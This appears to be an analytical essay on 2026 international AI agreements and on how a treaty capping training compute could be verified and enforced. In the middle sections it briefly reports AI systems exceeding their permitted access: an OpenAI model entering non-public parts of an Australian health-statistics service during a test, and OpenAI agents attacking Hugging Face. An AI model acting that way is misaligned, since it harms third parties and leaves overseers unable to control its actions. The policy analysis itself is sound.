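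Public opinion alone could plausibly stop a government from breaking an agreement when the breach is public, the gain is modest and voters are split. Import barriers or a missed deadline for publishing safety tests might fit that description. In the earlier model, voters add a small amount to P, the expected penalty, which can change a government's decision only if what it would lose by complying is already close to P. A government that expected a decisive lead from a secret training run would have little reason to fear such a small increase.

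## AI agreements so far: who signed and what followed

Voters can punish a government for breaking an AI agreement only if they can tell that it did. Breaches of most of the promises governments made about AI in the second half of 2026 would be hard to detect.

Governments have issued joint texts on AI since at least the Bletchley summit of 2023. The four agreements below are all recent, so they are better evidence of which states sign than of which comply.

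| Agreement | Date (2026) | Form | Parties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July | Founding agreement, probably a treaty | China and 28 other countries | None reported |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | September | Political understanding | United States, China | None announced |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November | Political declaration | Nine governments, nine companies | Independent evaluation of companies' models |
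| US–China understanding on military AI | 19 November | Known from a US official's description | United States, China | None announced |

### What the Paris signatories had to give up

A signature is most informative when a state must give up a lot to keep its promise. The countries where companies train the most capable models give up the most by keeping a promise to control frontier AI. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, and neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration.

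On a strict count, none of the nine governments has a leading developer in its country, but a looser count gives three. France has Mistral AI, Canada has Cohere, and the United Kingdom has Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company that did not sign. The other six governments (Bahrain, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) have less at stake.

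Most of the companies that signed are based in countries whose governments did not. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. Only Mistral AI, Cohere and the British video company Synthesia have home governments that signed. The companies promised to ensure compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but for OpenAI and Anthropic the authority at home is the US government, which made no commitment in Paris. France and Britain can regulate what these two companies sell in their markets, but have much less control over how they train models in America.

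Bahrain and Sierra Leone resemble the states in the earlier model that would behave well with or without an agreement. They have no frontier developers to supervise, so they can keep most of the promises without doing anything. They may also benefit, because the signatories want to make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. France and the United Kingdom took on more, since they would have to be strict with an industry they also want to attract. France's signature is still not very informative, because France hosted the meeting and hosts rarely refuse to sign their own declarations.

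This order is reversed for one promise, in which the governments agreed to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks, without fear of legal or professional retaliation. France, Finland and the Netherlands already have to provide protected channels for reporting breaches of many European Union laws, so keeping the promise requires fairly little change from them. In Bahrain, an autocracy, protecting people who publicly embarrass powerful institutions would be a larger change. But few people in Bahrain work on frontier models, so the promise may never be tested there.

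The table shows how an observer might detect a breach of the main promises.

| Promise in the Paris Declaration | Made by | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | All signatories | No publications, though there is no deadline |
| Create a public repository of evaluation material | All signatories | No repository, though there is no deadline |
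| Ensure compliance with national safety standards | All signatories | Violations that authorities tolerate, where standards exist |
| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | No channel, or retaliation against someone who used it |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Companies | A known risk that a company kept to itself |
| Support evaluation by independent experts | Companies | Very little, because of the qualifications attached |
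| Be able to shut models down, including during training | Companies | A failed shutdown, if outsiders learn of it |

Only the whistleblower promise is a firm commitment by governments alone. The governments "recognize the need" for clear laws on liability for large-scale damage, but a government that never passes such a law would not be breaking a promise.

The companies' promise on independent evaluation is weak. They agreed to support it where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". If a company can keep this promise by continuing its existing practices, the promise has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. The shutdown promise could be deeper because it also covers models that a company uses only internally, but outsiders would struggle to check whether companies keep it.

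### Joining one agreement and staying out of another

China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that representatives of 29 countries, including China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI's development beneficial, safe and equitable.

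An agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is almost always a treaty, and its signatories often still have to ratify it. The Shanghai agreement is therefore probably more legally binding than the Paris Declaration. But the aims that China Daily describes would not require any member to stop or change a particular AI project. A government could join for the benefits, which China presents as narrowing the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. The Paris signatories made more specific promises, so legal force may be a poor measure of how serious an agreement is.

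China objects to smaller groups that leave it out. On 16 November, a reporter asked its foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not divide over it along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The reporter's description doesn't match the Paris Declaration, which nine governments signed without the United States.

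The United States has been wary of broad agreements. President Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had attended the Paris meeting ten days earlier, but the United States did not sign.

Yet both governments made promises about AI to each other that autumn, so staying out of a multilateral agreement is poor evidence that a government is indifferent to the risks. It may think a large agreement would restrict it but not its main rival, or it may dislike who wrote the text. The bilateral agreements avoid both problems. They are also a more interesting test of compliance, because they involve the only two countries whose leading developers could seriously threaten each other's position.

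### What the United States and China promised each other

The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They followed through within about four months. In September, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reported that they had held their first dialogue on AI under the mechanism they use for trade negotiations.

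Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that they had agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

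| Promise | Made in | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start new talks on AI safety | May | First dialogue held in September |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | September | No public staffing plan or threshold for an alert |
| Hold another AI dialogue | September | Unclear whether it took place |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | November | No public explanation of how this will work |

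A promise to hold talks is easy to keep. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States. A government might therefore attend without intending to restrain its own developers, so attendance is weak evidence of restraint.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place on time. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Whether the promise was kept also depends on what counts as a dialogue. Xi raised AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a few remarks between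 leaders are probably not what the September agreement meant.

Missing the deadline would not be strong evidence of bad faith either. The governments had about nine weeks, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chayes and Chayes would attribute this sort of slippage to overstretched officials. It would be more worrying if the dialogue lapsed, or if the governments met repeatedly without settling how the incident channel should work.

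The incident channel matters more than the dialogue because a government that uses it to report an accident with one of its models may embarrass itself and reveal what the model can do. Bessent said that each side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident. But EconoTimes found no public statement of what would count as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

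OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a service that reports statistics on Australia's public health insurance. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry's computers during a test, it isn't clear from the public statements whether Washington would have to tell Beijing, or how quickly. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

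Some people on the Chinese side seem to recognise the problem. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved in the negotiations who said time had been very short in September, so the two sides left specific questions for November. The account argues that a spoken understanding is not enough. It says the governments should agree on what a major risk is, which incidents they must report, how fast, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. If they did, outsiders would have a much better idea of what counts as a breach, though they might still never hear about the incidents.

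### Humans in military decisions

The November understanding on military AI is even harder to assess, because the two governments described the same meeting differently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described keeping humans involved as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

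Xi had used almost the same words in Washington two months earlier. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him saying that the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". The public accounts don't show whether the American side was describing a new agreement or had mistaken a familiar Chinese position for one.

Bessent also described the promise in different ways. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. An automatic defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would break the first, broader version but not the second. If an AI system chose a thousand targets and a general approved the whole list in a minute, the second version would permit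 it, and the first might too, depending on what "involved" means.

The narrow version is shallow, since probably no government would want software to start a major operation without its leaders' approval. If competition between the two countries will not affect the understanding, as Bessent said in its favor, then it probably requires neither side to give up anything it would use to compete. The broad version could be deep, since a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. It would also be very difficult to check from outside, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

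The two countries had already made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. If Bessent's account is right, the Trump administration kept the principle and extended it to other military decisions. That would be slight evidence that AI promises survive a change of government, but this principle is easy for a new president to keep because it doesn't reduce his authority over the armed forces.

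Neither government has accepted a limit where it expects to gain from racing ahead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

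Some analysts are more hopeful about small steps. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on regular contact between officials and militaries suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable. That is plausible, since officials who already know each other may handle an incident better, even if the agreement that brought them together required little of either side.

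### Companies as a second test

Researchers can also study AI promises by looking at companies, since they decide how to train and test their models. They can compare companies that signed in Paris with those that didn't, such as Google and Meta, or with the signers' own earlier conduct. A company missing from the list didn't necessarily refuse to sign, because it may not have been invited or may have had no executive in Paris that day.

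Several of the companies had spoken publicly about AI's dangers before they signed. ABC News reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were among those who briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's risks on 23 September. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development. OpenAI also called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Less than seven weeks later, the companies that signed in Paris endorsed better sharing of information about serious incidents.

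The declaration seems to have screened for companies already inclined to comply, since at least some signatories were already asking for part of what it contains. Their signatures may still have an effect, because a company that has made a public promise may find it harder to change course when a competitor catches up. Amodei and Altman both acknowledged the pressure to keep developing AI quickly, and that pressure is the most likely reason for a company to break its promise later.

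Researchers could try to separate the two effects by comparing changes rather than levels. Suppose that signatory companies arranged outside evaluations for 60% of their new models in the year before the declaration and 80% in the year after, while other companies went from 30% to 40%. The gap between the groups afterwards would be 40 percentage points, but 30 of those points existed beforehand:

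change among signatories − change among other companies

(80 − 60) − (40 − 30) = 10

On these figures, the declaration could account for at most the remaining 10 points, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that the declaration had no effect on the companies that didn't sign. Both assumptions could be wrong, because some companies may have signed when they already planned to arrange more evaluations, and the declaration may have led customers to expect outside evaluation from every developer.

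Only nine companies signed, and several of them don't train frontier models, so a policy change at one or two developers could produce the whole difference.

Governments are harder to study in this way. The declaration was less than four weeks old on 5 December 2026, which is too soon to expect common technical standards or a shared repository. Even if the signatories deliver both within a year, their signatures may not be the reason. Public worry about catastrophic risks from AI was already growing before the Washington summit, and it could lead a government both to sign and to regulate its developers. A researcher could compare the signatories with governments that faced the same public pressure and stayed out, but the United States and China have no close equivalents among the governments that signed.

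It would be better evidence of an agreement's effect if a government did something that put it at a disadvantage and that it had little other reason to do. If the United States promptly told China about a serious accident with an American model, and China would never have discovered the accident itself, it would be hard to argue that the United States would have done so anyway. The public might never learn of the disclosure, because an incident channel is most useful when governments can speak on it in confidence.

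## How a binding AI agreement could be checked and enforced

Outsiders can check a promise about physical equipment more easily than a promise to report accidents in confidence. Suppose the United States, China and several other countries ratified a treaty that capped any single training run at 10²⁷ operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). If 100,000 advanced AI chips working together perform 10²⁶ operations a month, a company with that many chips would reach the cap after ten months, and a company with a million chips would reach it after one month.

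If a company's training run exceeded the cap, its engineers would know at once. Everyone else would learn of it only from those engineers, inspectors or spies. If the company acted on its own, its government could fine it or shut it down. If the government ordered or tolerated the run, the penalty would have to come from other countries, or from people at home who can act against their own government.

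### What inspectors could see

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a cap on large training runs as one of their examples. Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Countries would declare the chips they already have, and inspectors would count a sample and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

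Inspectors would then need to show that the chips had not carried out a prohibited run, which they could do by accounting for enough of the chips' time. In the example, a data centre with 100,000 chips can perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors confirm that 75% of its capacity went to permitted work, 3 × 10²⁶ operations remain unexplained, which is less than a third of the cap. But in a country with five such centres, the same percentage would leave 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations unexplained, so inspectors would have to confirm permitted use of about 84% of capacity to rule out a breach. The figures may not match exactly even when a country reports honestly, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵.

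Inspectors could confirm what chips did in several ways. They could read the code, which needs no new technology but exposes valuable secrets. They could repeat small parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Or they could limit how fast groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data with the outside world. Such a group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

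*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle check compliance by itself, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Simple versions exist, but probably not secure enough |
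| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal under questioning | Could start with little preparation |
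| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | In use already, but hard for third parties to check |

The staff-based layers rely on the large number of people who help build a frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations and having them meet regularly with inspectors. Nobody knows how reliable this would be, since it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. It may also become less reliable as AI takes over more of the engineering.

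Baker and colleagues give no timetable for the technical layers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated that a chip registry, inspections to count chips, and limits on data exchange could each be ready in under a year, given enough political will. They expected methods for re-running parts of declared work to take one to five years. They expected secure processors that sit beside AI chips and monitor them to take two to five, or until late 2026 to late 2029 if work had started immediately. Progress may be slower because funding is low. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for related hardware.

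More recent work supports this order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, which would give inspectors raw evidence about declared chips but not undeclared ones.

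Finding undeclared chips is probably the hardest part of checking an AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused mostly on monitoring known sites. The paper cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to find the chips made before tracking began.

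Governments could test verification methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported American chips are and who uses them, partly to test methods for later agreements. It describes on-site inspection as an established but invasive method, and lists as new the auditing of computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers. Such trials would show whether the methods work, but not whether a rival government would admit inspectors to its most secret laboratories.

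### Whether a penalty would follow

Even good inspections deter nobody if a breach has no consequences. Both verification studies mostly leave out enforcement, but Baker and colleagues do list what governments could do about a serious breach, from abandoning their own restraint to sanctions, export controls and even military attack. When the evidence is ambiguous, they recommend starting with smaller steps, such as asking for an explanation or a temporary pause at one site.

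The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violator to the United Nations Security Council. An AI inspectorate could do the same, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's sanctions. Any penalty for either country would have to come from other governments acting outside the Council.

There is some evidence that written penalties make treaties work better. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, who collected 224 statistical studies of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that showed promise. Procedures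 for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

This suggests that inspections without consequences would achieve little, but the evidence is weaker than the review's conclusions imply. Pooling studies doesn't remove selection bias if most of them share it. Among studies of social and civil outcomes, one of the largest benefits in the review was a fall in child labour associated with the GATT, a trade agreement. That might be a real effect of trade, but it closely resembles the false positives in Chaudoin and colleagues' placebo tests.

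Negotiators don't add enforcement provisions at random either. States that already intend to comply may accept penalties more readily, which would make the provisions look more effective than they are. But if, as Downs and colleagues argue, negotiators add penalties mainly to deep agreements that are hard to keep, the provisions could look less effective than they are.

The review also converted results to a common scale, the Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. An effect of 2 points with an uncertainty of 0.5 has a Z of 4, while an effect of 20 points with an uncertainty of 10 has a Z of only 2. A high Z can therefore mean that researchers measured a small effect precisely.

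These results also don't show how often states comply. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that an agreement can have low compliance and still be effective. If a country would have trained a model with 10²⁸ operations but stopped at 1.1 × 10²⁷ because of the treaty, it broke the cap but still cut the training run by almost 90%.

Hoffman and colleagues found larger treaty effects when studies measured them from signature than from ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' attitudes. An equally good explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing policy, as many were before they accepted the IMF's currency rules.

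Some evidence suggests that institutions matter as well as penalties. Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* found that air pollution was lower where international environmental organisations performed better between 2008 and 2018. One of the paper's referees objected that states choose environmental treaties with achievable targets, so this finding has a selection problem too. An AI treaty with penalties deserves somewhat more confidence than one without them, mainly because both the theory and the case histories suggest that penalties improve compliance.

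### Enforcement at home in four jurisdictions

A treaty binds states, but the cap would mostly have to restrain companies. The table compares how four jurisdictions could write the cap into domestic law and who could enforce it.

| | How the treaty takes effect at home | Who could act against a company | Protection for whistleblowers | Independent checks on the state's own projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
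| United States | Two-thirds of the Senate must consent, and Congress would probably have to pass a law | Courts, state attorneys general, and a federal agency if Congress empowers one | Partial, including under California law | Congressional committees and inspectors general, largely in secret |
| European Union | Binds the EU and its members once the Council concludes it, usually with Parliament's consent | The European Commission, subject to EU courts | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Left to member states |
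| United Kingdom | Needs an Act of Parliament to change domestic law | A regulator that Parliament would have to empower | Yes for most workers, not for intelligence staff | A parliamentary committee, largely in secret |
| China | The national legislature's Standing Committee approves ratification, and specific laws carry it out | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Rewards for some reports to the authorities | None outside the party and the state |

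The American government can accept a duty that its own courts then decline to enforce. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice without a law from Congress, even though a treaty bound the United States to obey it. Texas then executed Medellín, a Mexican prisoner, without the review the judgment required. A cap on training would almost certainly also need a law to define the offence and give someone the power to inspect.

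Federal policy in late 2026 relied on voluntary promises. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The companies promised strong internal controls and work with outside auditors, but the text stated no consequences for ignoring it. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. Under a treaty, too, a government couldn't penalise a breach that auditors reported only to the company responsible.

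California has gone further with a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. In September 2026, California also became the first state to pass a law on standards for AI audits, according to The News International.

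On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A state can therefore take a leading developer to court without waiting for the president or Congress. But California sued four months after the attack, and a company that exceeded a training cap might not harm anyone until much later. Until then, a court might have no victim to compensate and, without a law on the cap, no rule to apply. California also has no power to inspect a secret federal project.

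The European Union has the most direct power over companies that want to sell there. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of the hypothetical cap. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has much less power over a model that an American company trains in America and never offers in Europe. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

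In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can keep blocking ratification. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has technical staff who could help check compliance with a cap. But the government set it up without legal power to make companies cooperate, so Parliament would need to grant that power.

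China's government can probably stop a company faster than any of the others, because its ministries can issue orders with little risk that a court will overrule them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public, so they don't reach every training run. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). If the life cycle includes training, the new laws could give regulators authority at the stage that a cap covers, but they would not give anyone outside the state a way to check the state.

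Foreign governments would therefore have different worries about each signatory. They might trust an American president's intentions but doubt that Congress would pass the law. They would have less reason to doubt that China's government could control its companies, and more reason to worry about what it had secretly told them to do.

Whistleblower protections are weakest for secret government programmes, the cases that would worry treaty partners most. An American, British or Chinese official who told foreign inspectors about a classified training run could go to prison. The EU's whistleblower rules do not cover classified information. Legislators who oversee secret programmes can object in private, but they usually can't tell other countries what they found. Strong domestic enforcement is therefore good evidence that a government will hold its companies to the cap, but much weaker evidence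 that it will obey the cap itself. To provide better evidence of the government's own compliance, the treaty would have to give foreign inspectors their own right of access and let officials speak to them without fear of prosecution.

### How quickly a signature could lose its value

Even a government that signs sincerely could abandon restraint within months if a rival makes a breakthrough or a military crisis breaks out, perhaps before its legislature has voted on the treaty.

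Suppose a new signatory has a 90% chance of complying at first, and in every half-year there is a 10% chance that its cost of restraint rises above the expected penalty for good. After two years, the chance that it is still complying is

0.9 × 0.9⁴ = 0.59, or 59%

In a slower-moving field, where that risk was 1% per half-year, the figure would still be 86%. Relying on a two-year-old signature would be a much larger mistake in AI than in an area such as fishing quotas.

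The cap would also go out of date. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less computing power to reach the same ability. If the amount halved every year, a dangerous model that took 4 × 10²⁷ operations at signing would take 10²⁷ two years later, and a country could build it without breaking the treaty. The cap might then fail to prevent dangerous models even if every signatory complied with it.

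Lowering the cap would deal with this for a while but would bring smaller facilities under the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first task to become unmanageable as the cap falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones stay manageable for longer. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could block a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

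### Terms that would make joining informative

In the earlier model, if the expected penalty exceeds the benefit of membership, only compliers sign. Negotiators can try to meet that condition by strengthening inspections and penalties, or by withholding the benefits until a state has shown it will comply.

They could do the latter in stages. In the first year, each state might register its chips. In the second it would admit inspectors, and only in the third would the cap apply and members gain full access to one another's chips and research. Suppose that 90% of future compliers and 60% of future violators complete the first stage, and that of those, 90% of the compliers and 30% of the violators complete the second. If the odds of compliance start at 1 to 1, they become

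1 × (90/60) × (90/30) = 4.5

which is a probability of 82%. Observers learn this before the cap takes effect, and a state that drops out at the second stage has collected few of the benefits.

The treaty could also require a state to take certain steps before it joins, as the IMF generally did. A state might have to pass the domestic law, fund a regulator and protect whistleblowers before it could deposit its ratification. These steps are hard to fake because outsiders can read the law and check whether the regulator has staff. They would also expose the problem with many American signatures, because the United States could not become a party unless the president got the law through Congress.

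Inspections should start before members receive the main benefits, so that a member gains little by delaying inspections for years, as North Korea did. An AI treaty could suspend any member that missed the deadline for admitting inspectors, without anyone having to prove that the member was hiding something.

Review dates would address signatures that no longer reflect what a state intends. Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, argues that many environmental treaties struggle because their terms stay fixed while science and economic conditions change. AI negotiators could let the cap expire every year unless the members renewed it, at a new level if necessary. Each renewal would be fresh evidence of what governments intended. A state whose costs of complying had risen could leave openly instead of cheating, but it could also leave easily just when the others most wanted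 it to stay.

### The price of demanding terms

Each of these terms gives a government another reason not to join. Inspectors might see military secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a rival could copy. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could defeat the treaty. China would have to let foreigners into facilities that its own citizens aren't allowed to ask about.

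A strict treaty might attract countries that hold 20% of the world's AI chips and all comply, while a looser one attracts countries that hold 90% and keep two-thirds of that capacity within the rules. The looser treaty has a lower compliance rate, but it keeps three times as much computing power within the rules, 60% of the world's total against 20%. It is probably the better choice for a rule that reduces risk a little each time somebody follows it, such as routine safety testing.

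A cap is different because one country can defeat its purpose by training a dangerous model, even if all the others comply. The loose treaty might then do more harm than good if it reassured governments that should have stayed alert. But the strict treaty also fails if the United States or China stays out. A small agreement that both could accept may be the most realistic start. Hoffman and colleagues' review modestly supports this, as it found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects.

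States that stay out of an agreement because its terms are strict sometimes join later. Barrett et al. (2024) argue that the Montreal Protocol and the rules on oil tankers succeeded because each new member increased the pressure on the rest to join. Tankers that meet those rules now carry over 99% of the oil shipped by sea.

The chip industry could create similar pressure. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. If the countries that host these firms agreed to supply only members, non-members would struggle to get advanced chips. The Netherlands would therefore be important to a binding cap even though it has no leading AI developer. But China regards Taiwan as part of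 its territory, so deciding who could sign for TSMC's factories would cause a serious dispute.

Scher and Thiergart stress that access for inspectors can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so a treaty signed soon would need the most intrusive inspections. Governments could join more easily if they waited for devices that reveal less, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that some of those devices might not be ready until 2029.
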